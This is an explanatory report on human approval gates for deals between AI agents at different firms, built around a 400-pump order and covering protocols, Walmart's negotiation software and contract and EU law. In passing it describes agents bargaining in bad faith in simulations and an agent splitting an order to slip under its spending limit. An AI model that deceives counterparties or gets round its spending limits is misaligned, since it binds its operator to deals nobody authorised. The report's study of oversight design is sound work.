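# Human approval gates for exchanges between AI agents

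## Agents, operators and the human gate

A human approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until an authorised person approves, changes or refuses its next action. These gates become important when agents working for different organisations deal with each other. One company's agent can ask for a price, another company's agent can quote one and the first can accept it, all within seconds and without anyone at either company having decided to buy or sell. A gate pauses this exchange at a chosen point for a person's decision. A two-sided gate requires a decision from someone at each company, because neither company's staff can see the other's affairs or answer for its risks.

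### Agents and the people who answer for them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The paper distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents deal with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site, as well as with their user. It distinguishes them from traditional software because they can adapt to instructions that don't fully spell out the task. For example, an agent told to "get us 400 pumps by the end of March at a sensible price" must work out which suppliers to approach, what to tell them and how hard to bargain.

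Most of the new agents consist of a language model and some software around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describe how the two work together in a loop: the agent plans a step, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The software that runs the loop is the harness. It turns the model's text into real actions, such as sending an email or calling a supplier's ordering system, and turns the results back into text for the model. Because the agent's actions go through the harness, that is a natural place to make one of them wait. (Words like "plan" describe outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them. Reid and colleagues are explicit that they imply nothing about understanding or intent.)

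AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so some person or company has to answer for what an agent does. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and carries that responsibility. Reid and colleagues instead use the term "principal", meaning the party on whose authority the agent acts. In a business, the operator and the principal are usually the same. The counterparty is the other operator in an exchange, or the agent acting for it.

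A counterparty also needs a way to tell whose agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which means verifying a person's or company's identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when, for example, a dispute leads to legal action.

### An order for 400 pumps

Suppose firm A needs 400 pumps and firm B makes them. A has a purchasing agent and B has a sales agent. A's agent may spend up to $50,000 without approval. B's price is $625 a pump, so the order comes to $250,000, five times the limit.

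The exchange starts when A's operations manager gives A's agent an instruction. Working inside A, the agent reads stock records and old invoices, compares suppliers and drafts a message. It then sends the message to B. Each point where something passes from one side to the other is a crossing, and the pump order has four.

| Crossing | Direction | What passes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | A to B | Number of pumps, specification, date needed | B learns what A is short of, and how soon A needs it |
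| Offer | B to A | $625 a pump, a delivery date, how long the price holds | B may have to honour the price if A accepts |
| Acceptance | A to B | Agreement to buy 400 pumps for $250,000 | A owes the money and B owes the pumps |
| Delivery data | A to B | Site address, unloading hours, a contact's name and phone number | B holds details of A's premises and staff |

Only the acceptance commits A to pay, but the enquiry already reveals that A needs 400 pumps by a fixed date. This gives B a reason to quote a higher price, and A cannot delete the date from B's records. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has made a binding commitment or transferred data to another organisation, its organisation cannot undo that alone. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a dispute clause or the courts, all of which work at human speed or slower.

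Exchanges with an agent on both sides are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted companies about the market in mid-2026 and found that they rarely set out to make agents work together, and that those letting agents deal with outsiders mostly limit them to narrow tasks. Some deals like the pump order already have an agent on one side, though. Agents from a company called Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within set limits, while people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard adding an agent on the suppliers' side as a near-term extension of that system.

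### Holding an action for a person

A human gate on A's side would go between drafting the acceptance and sending it. After A's agent drafts the message, the harness checks the $250,000 order against the $50,000 limit, withholds the message and sends an approval request to a reviewer, here A's purchasing manager. She can approve the order, refuse it or change it. If she cuts it to 300 pumps, the message no longer accepts B's offer, and B has to agree to the change. If she doesn't respond, the message is not sent.

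Escalation means passing a decision from an agent to a person with authority to make it. If the purchasing manager may sign for only $100,000, the request has to go to someone above her. An agent can also escalate where there is no gate, for instance by asking for help when it is stuck or cannot make sense of its task. That kind of escalation starts with the agent's own output, whereas a gate should apply regardless of whether the agent judges that it needs help.

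For the same reason, an instruction telling the agent to check before spending more than $50,000 makes a poor gate. Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what someone meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. For example, A's agent might apply the limit to each delivery and split the pumps over five deliveries. A check in the harness does not depend on the model's interpretation, although someone still has to write it correctly.

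Chan and colleagues describe a somewhat wider concept, the oversight layer. It consists of a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which someone can reject the action or supply missing information. Both parts have to work, because if the monitoring misses the $250,000 order, the purchasing manager never sees the interface. Chan and colleagues also allow a trusted automated system to intervene, especially where the layer flags many actions. That may well be useful, but it is not a human gate because no person makes the decision.

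In a two-sided gate, B has a reviewer too. When A's acceptance arrives, B's sales manager decides whether B's systems may act on it by reserving stock and scheduling production. If B's offer is binding, that review is too late to stop the deal, so the crossing B most needs to hold is its own offer. One order of pumps has four crossings with a possible decision on each side, or eight decisions in all. A firm that stopped for all eight would gain little from having an agent, so operators have to choose which ones to keep.

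### In the loop, on the loop, or reading the log

A person is "in the loop" if an action cannot happen until she decides, and "on the loop" if the action goes ahead by itself while she watches and can step in. Someone who reads the log afterwards is neither in nor on the loop. The same terms appear in debates over autonomous weapons, where a human in the loop has to initiate the weapon's action and a human on the loop can abort it. People often use "human in the loop" to mean only that somebody is involved somewhere, but the narrower sense is more useful.

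For the pump order, the difference matters when the purchasing manager is at lunch. If she is in the loop, the acceptance waits for her. If she is on the loop, it goes out, and A has bought $250,000 worth of pumps by the time she gets back. If she only reviews the log on Monday, she finds a contract that is several days old.

Watching works only if there is time to step in, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene. Operators can agree to allow some time. If A and B agree that either may cancel an order within 24 hours, a manager who watches the orders come through has a real chance of stopping a bad one. But cancelling cannot take back the enquiry or the delivery data, because B has already received them.

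A firm that reads the log afterwards cannot prevent anything, but it can find out which orders it should have stopped and what produced them. Only the first arrangement, with a person in the loop, is a human gate. It ensures that a person decides, but that person may decide badly, because reviewers miss things and tire of being asked.

### Two older practices

The best-known rule requiring more than one person comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The United States Air Force calls it the two-person concept. Under the Air Force's *AFI91-101* (2020), the rule is meant to reduce the chances that someone alone could make a mistake with a weapon or tamper with it, and to expose any such act.

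Each member of the two-person team must be certified under a personnel reliability programme, have completed training, know the task's safety and security requirements, and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised step promptly. A member who spots one must act at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team.

An Air Force team is only partly like a two-sided gate. Its two members normally serve the same organisation and work on the same task, whereas the managers at A and B see different records and want different prices. The rules for US units at allied bases come a little closer, since a foreign national may join the team if the host nation puts its people through an equivalent reliability programme.

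The other practice protects information. Governments and armed forces run separate networks for material of different secrecy, and sometimes have to move documents between them. The Australian government's guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) calls these networks "security domains", which may differ in their security policies and in how far their owners trust them. A cross domain solution is a controlled connection between them that has to keep secrets from leaking into a less protected network and malicious software from entering a more protected one. The Australian *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025) recommend set procedures, partly to keep data that only Australians may see out of unsuitable foreign systems.

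A person reviews the material at some of these transfer points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists human review in its catalogue of security controls, as one of thirty enhancements to the control on information flow. These enhancements mainly serve cross-domain needs. The text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(9) Human Reviews*, requires an organisation to specify which information flows need a human review and under what conditions. Anyone designing a gate for agents has to make the same two decisions.

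Under the control's guidance, organisations should use automated filters wherever a filter can decide, and people mainly where full automation is impossible or as a complement to the filters. A spending gate exists for a different reason. Software can detect that a $250,000 order exceeds $50,000, but Firm A stops the order so that someone with authority can judge whether the purchase is worth making.

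### Three settings in which agents meet

How much the reviewer at A can assume depends on what A and B share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an exchange.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If A and B are divisions of the same group, for example, the group can set both agents' limits, read both logs and reverse the order if it was a mistake. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

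Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from a mediator such as an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues include in this tier a purchasing agent that deals with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement, so the pump order belongs here if A and B have one. The agreement can specify what "delivery" or "authorise payment" means, which message formats the agents use and who settles disputes. Each firm still controls only its own agent and by default sees only its own logs. A's gate can stop A's acceptance of the offer, but A cannot tell whether anyone at B looked at it unless the agreement requires B to disclose that.

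In open environments, no authority governs both sides. A's agent finds B's on the public internet, and nobody vouches for either. Counterparties distrust each other by default, and they trust each other more only where both have voluntarily adopted a public standard, such as one for proving identity. A's purchasing manager therefore has to judge whether $625 is a fair price, and also make sure that firm B exists and that the agent quoting the price acts for it.

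An organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy its agent there, however capable the agent is. An exchange can also change tier partway through. If B's agent sends a link to an outside payment page and A's agent follows it, the two firms' agreement no longer governs what happens next, and A's agent is operating in the open.

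## Why each side needs its own decision-maker

A's purchasing manager can check the pump order against A's budget, stock and plans, but not whether B has 400 pumps to sell or whether B's agent had permission to offer them at $625. B's sales manager has the same problem with A. The order depends on facts at both firms, and no single person can see all of them, so a gate on only one side leaves part of the order unexamined.

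### What one firm cannot see or undo

Reid and colleagues call this problem cross-organisational opacity. A firm can't inspect the design, settings or current state of a counterparty's agent, and its own logs and monitoring don't cover the other firm's systems unless the two firms connect them. If B's agent writes that another buyer is about to take the pumps, A's manager can't tell whether that is true. Agents have bargained in bad faith in simulations, so the claim may be false even if B has promised to deal fairly and means it.

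Opacity also makes it hard to establish afterwards what the agents agreed. Suppose A's log shows an order for 400 pumps and B's shows 440. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) calls such disputes "my-log-versus-your-log", since each firm wrote its own record and could have altered it.

The damage is worse because A can't reverse what happens on B's side. By the time A notices a mistake, B may already be setting stock aside, shipping goods or hiring subcontractors. Reid and colleagues use the term "unsanctioned transaction" for a deal that an agent makes without its operator's authority. In their example, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. The negotiation takes days, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the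 start, it closes a deal above the new limit. In practice, the company's only recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

A reviewer at the seller would not have caught the mistake, because it was in records that only the buyer held. To the seller, this looked like an ordinary sale to a customer with money to spend. The buyer needed its own person to confirm the deal before it closed.

The two firms may also understand the same word differently, such as "deadline" or "authorised" in a message field. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. Neither agent reports an error, because each acts correctly on its own reading. A common message format doesn't solve this, because it specifies which fields a message has but not what the firms mean by them. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study from IBM, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) likewise point out that two firms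 can hold identical records of a deal and still disagree about what it obliges them to do.

### The pump order with and without gates

Suppose that four things are wrong with the pump order:

- A has 150 good pumps at a site it has just closed, so it needs only 250 more. Nobody has entered them in the stock records, but A's purchasing manager knows about them.
- B can make 500 pumps by the end of March, but its sales manager has promised 300 of them to another customer over the telephone. Only 200 are left, and B's records don't show it yet.
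- A's enquiry specified stainless steel, and B's agent has drafted an offer of cast-iron pumps.
- A takes "delivery by 31 March" to mean that the pumps are at its site by then. B takes it to mean that they have left the factory.

A's gate holds its acceptance. B's gate holds its offer, since a binding offer would leave B nothing to decide later.

| Fault | No gate | Gate at A only | Gate at B only | Gates at both |
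|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs only 250 | Uncaught | A's manager can catch it | Uncaught | A's manager can catch it |
| B has only 200 left | Uncaught | Uncaught | B's manager can catch it | B's manager can catch it |
| Wrong metal | Uncaught | A's manager can catch it | B's manager can catch it | Either can catch it |
| Two meanings of "delivery" | Uncaught | Probably uncaught | Probably uncaught | Uncaught unless they compare readings |

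Without a gate, the agents close the deal within seconds and no one catches its faults. A owes $250,000 for pumps made of the wrong metal, including $93,750 for pumps it doesn't need. B has sold twice as many pumps as it can supply.

If only A has an approval gate, A's purchasing manager cuts the order to 250 and insists on stainless steel. B's agent agrees at once because B's records still list 500 pumps as available. Although A's manager did her job well, A will be 50 pumps short at the end of March. So A has a reason to want a reviewer at B even if it doesn't care about B's interests.

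If only B has a gate, its sales manager corrects the metal and offers 200 pumps. A's agent accepts them and looks for another 200 elsewhere, although A needs only 50 more. B's manager could not have known that and had little reason to ask, since suppliers seldom question whether a customer is buying too much.

With both gates, B offers 200 stainless steel pumps, and A's manager accepts them and tells A's agent to find 50 more. The misunderstanding about delivery can still remain, because both managers can approve "31 March" while taking it to mean different things. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits, so that people on each side can compare them. That would help here only if the acknowledgement spelled the terms out, as in "unloaded at A's site by 31 March".

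Software could do some of this checking. Eberhardt and Habiba discuss an airline that needs hotel rooms for stranded passengers, and argue that each organisation must separately authorise the resulting obligation. They propose that each organisation run a program, called a gateway, that checks every deal against its own accounts. The buyer's gateway adds up the money already committed, the money reserved for other pending deals and the most that this deal could cost, and refuses the deal if the total exceeds the budget. The seller's gateway does the same with stock. B's records show no pumps allocated, so its gateway would allow the offer of 400, which is within the capacity of 500. If the records included the 300 that the manager promised by telephone, the total would be 700 and the gateway would refuse.

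The gateway is only as reliable as the ledger behind it, and a person on the gateway's side may know what the ledger leaves out. Eberhardt and Habiba have specified the gateways but not built them, and they acknowledge that a firm controlling its own gateway could use it to sign false statements.

Their design does offer B a better place for its gate. The seller makes an offer, the buyer accepts, and the seller then confirms, committing its stock only at that last step. If A and B agree to work this way, B's agent can quote freely and B's manager can decide once there is a real order. Whether the offer binds B before then depends on their agreement and on contract law.

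### How much a second reviewer adds

With the cast-iron pumps, unlike the stock problems, both managers can see the fault, and either can stop the deal by refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 30% of such faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

Independence is a generous assumption. If the metal appears only in a part number on the last page, it is hard for both managers to spot. They may also be reading summaries written by the same language model, with the same omission. In statistics, the correlation *r* measures how far their misses coincide, with 0 meaning no linear association. If the managers' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, then:

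joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The part before the plus sign is the joint miss rate for independent errors, and the part after it is what the correlation adds. With both miss rates at 30%, the square root is 0.21. At *r* = 0.5, the joint miss rate is therefore 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, more than double the 9% for independent errors. At *r* = 1, the managers miss exactly the same faults, so the joint miss rate is 30%, the same as with one manager.

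A weak reviewer adds little to a strong one. If A's manager misses 10%, B's misses 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 9.9%, almost exactly what A's manager would miss alone. A second reviewer can also make matters worse. If each manager relaxes because the other is checking too, and both miss rates rise to 45%, the joint rate at the same correlation is 32.6%, compared with 10% for A's manager reviewing carefully alone.

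This arithmetic does not apply to the 300 pumps that B promised by telephone. A's manager misses that fault every time, however carefully she reviews, because nothing she can look at shows it. The combined miss rate is therefore the same as that of B's manager alone. Only he or she can catch the fault, so removing B's gate raises the miss rate from 30% to 100%.

If many faults are visible to only one side, what each manager can see matters more than how correlated their errors are. Suppose that, of 100 faulty orders, 40 have a fault only A can see, 40 have one only B can see, and 20 have one both can see. If each manager misses 30% of the faults visible to them, a gate at A alone lets through 58 orders: 12 with faults only A can see, all 40 with faults only B can see, and 6 with faults both can see. Gates at both let through about 26 if the managers' errors are independent and about 28 if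 the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has published the real proportions for exchanges between agents, and they will differ from trade to trade. But it would be a mistake to judge the second gate only as a second opinion, because most of the improvement in this example comes from faults A's manager couldn't see.

### Designs that put people on both sides

Few published designs ask for people on both sides, and those that do have little standing. One is the OpenClaw Interchange Protocol (OCIP), a set of rules for messages between agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. OpenClaw Enterprise's *OCIP Protocol Reference* marks every agent-generated message as unable to commit the agent's user. The rule covers both sender and receiver, so a person has to approve any commitment by either agent.

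The software checks for commitments in two ways. Some types of exchange, such as a request to lend two engineers to a project, carry a flag. The software also searches the text for thirteen words, including "agree", "reserve", "confirm" and "guarantee". This word list can miss a commitment. "We'll take all 400 at that price" contains none of the words, so the flag would have to catch it. The list can also send a harmless message to a person, such as a question that mentions a "deadline".

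OCIP also limits exchanges between agents to three rounds by default, after which they must go to humans. Nobody can extend the limit during an exchange. Each side logs what it shared and withheld in its own audit system. However, the reference doesn't require a reviewer from each side when the limit is reached, and its flow diagram shows only the receiving agent escalating.

A and B could not use OCIP for the pump order in any case, because it covers departments within one company and blocks every exchange between different companies. Administrators cannot grant exceptions. OCIP is also one software project's documentation, not a standard that firms have agreed on.

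Pan's blog post *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots* describes a customer's purchasing agent and a supplier's support agent going back and forth eleven times over a disputed invoice. Each follows its own company's rules until the exchange stops, and nobody at either company notices. The usual triggers for calling in a person depend on signs of human frustration, which neither agent shows. Pan would instead cap the number of turns and check whether the set of proposed solutions is getting smaller. When a limit is reached, the system should alert a person at each company, because if only the supplier's agent escalates, the supplier's engineer ends up arguing with the customer's agent.

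Pan suggests that the commercial contract require each side to give the other a human review after an agreed number of turns or hours. The advice is sensible, but it is one person's proposal, and Pan gives no results from a company that has tried it. Pan also observes that no current specification defines whose human should be alerted when two agents get stuck.

Other designs put a human approver on only one side. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) would let an agent ask questions and draft non-binding proposals, but would require its principal's approval before it agreed to a price, a volume or binding language. In one example, a purchasing agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but must escalate if the supplier asks for $62,000. The design gives the supplier no matching reviewer. GAIA is a specification with a test plan, so there is no evidence yet of how many unauthorised commitments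 it would stop.

Payment protocols also concentrate on the buyer. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes it, shoppers who are present approve a specific cart that the merchant has signed, while those who are absent approve a general purchase in advance, within set bounds. The merchant's signature shows that its system issued the cart, but not that a person at the merchant looked at it.

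The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts two relevant drafts, neither of which is a standard. The *CHEQ* draft, now expired, would have let only the person an agent acts for confirm its proposed actions before they took effect. Mih's draft, an individual submission that expires on 7 January 2027, involves both organisations. Each signs its part of a joint record, which can show escalation to a human as an outcome, but two agents could complete the whole exchange without a person on either side.

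No recognised standard appears to require a human decision on each side of an exchange between agents. For now, the two-sided gate is a design principle supported by good arguments, so A can count on a reviewer at B only if B agrees to provide one.

### Delay, cost and small deals

One objection is that two reviews take longer than one. If B's manager takes four working hours to release the offer and A's takes another four to accept it, the reviews add a working day to the pump order. That delay hardly matters for pumps due at the end of March, but it would end a deal whose price holds for only ten minutes.

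Waiting can also tie up money. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, the buyer reserves the full cost when it accepts an offer. Even if the seller's deadline passes, the buyer must keep the money reserved until the seller closes the offer, because a confirmation may already be on its way. If B's manager were away for three days, A could not spend the reserved $250,000 on B's pumps or anything else during that time.

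Two reviewers also refuse more sound orders than one does. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse 9.75%.

The best evidence on cost comes from Walmart, where Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that hiring more buyers for these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Pactum co-founder Martin Rand wanted to take the human out of "at least one side of the equation", according to Fortune (2021).

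MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how Walmart's staff choose suppliers and decide in advance which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. A chatbot then presents the options to a person at the supplier, who decides for the supplier. Nobody at Walmart looks at a deal that stays within the limits set in advance. Deals outside those limits go to the buyer's team, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the company's own description of its product.

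The chatbot has produced good commercial results for Walmart. In the pilot, it reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, in 11 days on average, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing Harvard Business Review. Walmart saved 1.5% on negotiated spending and gained an average of 35 more days to pay. As it extended the system to larger suppliers and other countries, average savings reached 7% to 10%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. These figures don't measure how many bad deals a reviewer at Walmart would have stopped.

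The arrangement is still a fair argument against requiring two gates everywhere. It works with one person because Walmart's staff decide beforehand and the software keeps to their decision. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, these tools produce deterministic outcomes, unlike many AI products. An agent that writes its own offers in free text isn't guaranteed to keep to the staff's decision, and replacing the supplier's person with another agent would remove the only human who looks at each deal.

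Companies using similar technology also differ in when they require human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI settle the terms for restocking frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates the price and a human expert approves the final agreement.

Reviewing a small deal can cost more than it saves. Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a manager's time and costs $10. Two reviews cost $20, which is half the value of a $40 refund but less than 0.01% of the pump order. If 2% of refunds are mistaken and a reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes, each $10 review prevents an average loss of 56 cents. Pan would let agents settle such deals alone if they are reversible and capped in value, and would enforce the cap through the agent's access rights, not its instructions.

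For larger concessions, such as a substantial service credit, Pan asks for approval only on the side that grants them. One gate can be enough when only one side gives something up. If B gives A a credit and gets nothing in return, B has most of the risk and most of the relevant facts. In the pump order, both firms take on an obligation, so each has something to check.

A cancellation period, which Reid and colleagues recommend for deals between agents, can replace a gate on some of the deals in between. The managers then don't have to approve every order, provided that somebody does look before the period ends. Some delay remains, because if A may cancel within 24 hours, B has to either wait a day before it starts making pumps or start at its own risk.

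## What law and official guidance require

Contract law lets firms A and B trade the pumps without anyone at either firm reviewing the deal. The rules that require human involvement mostly protect individuals, such as loan applicants and job seekers. Financial regulators have also begun to ask for human approval of agents' riskier actions. Hardly any of these rules cover what happens on the counterparty's side.

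### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached (Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*). An electronic agent here is any program that acts without a person reviewing each action, so the rule covers simple ordering software as well as language models.

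A contract normally requires each party to intend it, and software has no intentions in the legal sense. Under UETA, the intention comes from the people who program and use the software. So if A's harness fails to hold the acceptance, A can't escape the $250,000 order merely by showing that its purchasing manager never saw it.

UETA gives more protection when a person makes the mistake. A buyer at A who orders directly from B's sales agent and types 4,000 pumps instead of 400 can undo the order under section 10 if B's agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell B promptly, return or destroy whatever she received as B instructs, and not have benefited from it. B can avoid this risk by having its agent ask her to confirm the order, so it has a reason to add that step. If A's own agent makes the mistake, A doesn't have this protection and usually has to rely on the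 general law of mistake.

A party that is mistaken about a price can sometimes escape the contract if the other side knew of the mistake, but this rule may not help if nobody was watching the trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2, which gained from the trades, had used a program, so the majority examined what its programmer had known. It found that he had not written the program to exploit such a mistake, and it upheld the contracts.

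A human gate could change the outcome of a case like this. If B's agent offered the pumps at $6.25 each instead of $625, and A's purchasing manager read the offer before accepting it, A could hardly claim that nobody had noticed the error.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting with the same starting point as UETA. The Model Law takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under Article 5, the lack of human review does not by itself make a contract invalid. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not change the attribution. According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, the law itself requires no human oversight, although Article 2 preserves any other law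 that does.

Countries can also adopt an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It prevents a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

At $6.25 each, 400 pumps would cost $2,500. B could not reasonably have expected its agent to offer that price, and A should have realised this, so A could not hold B to it. Suppose instead that A's agent applies its spending limit to each of five deliveries and accepts the full order. Because the price is ordinary and B doesn't know about the limit, the second condition isn't met, and Article 8 doesn't release A from the order. A's private gate can stop an acceptance from going out, but if one is sent anyway, the gate gives A no claim against B.

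### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The Act does not class ordinary purchasing as high-risk, so this requirement does not apply to the pump order.

If A were instead hiring someone to maintain the pumps, a staffing agency, firm C, might use an agent to rank candidates, and A might use another to choose five of them for interview. Both agents would be high-risk systems if they were built for recruitment.

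Article 14(1) requires such a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts its own name on it. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the Act's word for what this report calls the operator) to carry out, or do both.

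Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available for that.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
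- Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

In the hiring example, A's manager could interview a sixth candidate the agent had rejected, or ignore the agent's choices altogether. She could also stop the agent before it sent any invitations.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, perhaps through instructions or an on-screen warning. The article contains no test of whether the overseer resists that bias, and a warning may do little for a manager reviewing her fortieth ranking of the week.

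These powers don't add up to a human gate, either. Article 14 generally allows an overseer who is only on the loop.

Paragraph 5 does require a gate for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

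The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, allow the two people to come from different organisations. But both people check the same match, and the Act doesn't require them to represent different interests, so the rule is closer to the Air Force's two-person concept than to a two-sided gate.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

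A and C would each need an overseer for its own agent, so the hiring exchange would have a responsible person at each firm. This falls short of a two-sided gate because Article 26 doesn't require C to hold back the ranking until its overseer approves it, or to tell A whether she looked at it.

These duties under Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU's Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

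### The GDPR and the person who follows a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and already covers the hiring example. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a job can have such an effect. Article 22 does not apply to the pump order because it is not a decision about a person, even though A sends B an employee's name and telephone number.

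The right does not apply if a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore bring in a human reviewer either before the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or afterwards at the affected person's request. The later review does not work as a gate because the decision has already been made.

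The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines they adopted in 2018 that an organisation can't satisfy the law by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The review has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They should also consider all the relevant data, which would be difficult if their screen showed only a score.

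The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

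The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

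The judgment doesn't specify how carefully an employee at the lender must think, or exactly when reliance becomes strong. But it does mean that the automated part of the process can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off at the end.

The same reasoning could apply to firm C in recruitment. If A's manager simply interviews whoever C's agent ranks highest, a court might treat the ranking as the decision, even though C hires nobody. C's legal duties would then depend on how A's manager behaves, which C can't see. C therefore has a reason to require a genuine review at A in their contract. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to making one firm responsible for a weak gate at the other.

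### Guidance written with agents in mind

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the risk. Each institution therefore provides its own human overseer and has considerable freedom to decide where one is needed. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party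 AI tools* reports that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has, and that uses such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls.

An institution also remains accountable for AI that another company builds or runs for it. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This covers a purchasing agent that a bank rents from a software company, but not the supplier's sales agent it negotiates with, because the bank isn't using the sales agent to deliver its own services.

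The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) AI risk management guidelines take effect in two stages. Institutions need governance and risk assessment in place from 7 October 2027 and human oversight by 7 October 2028, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

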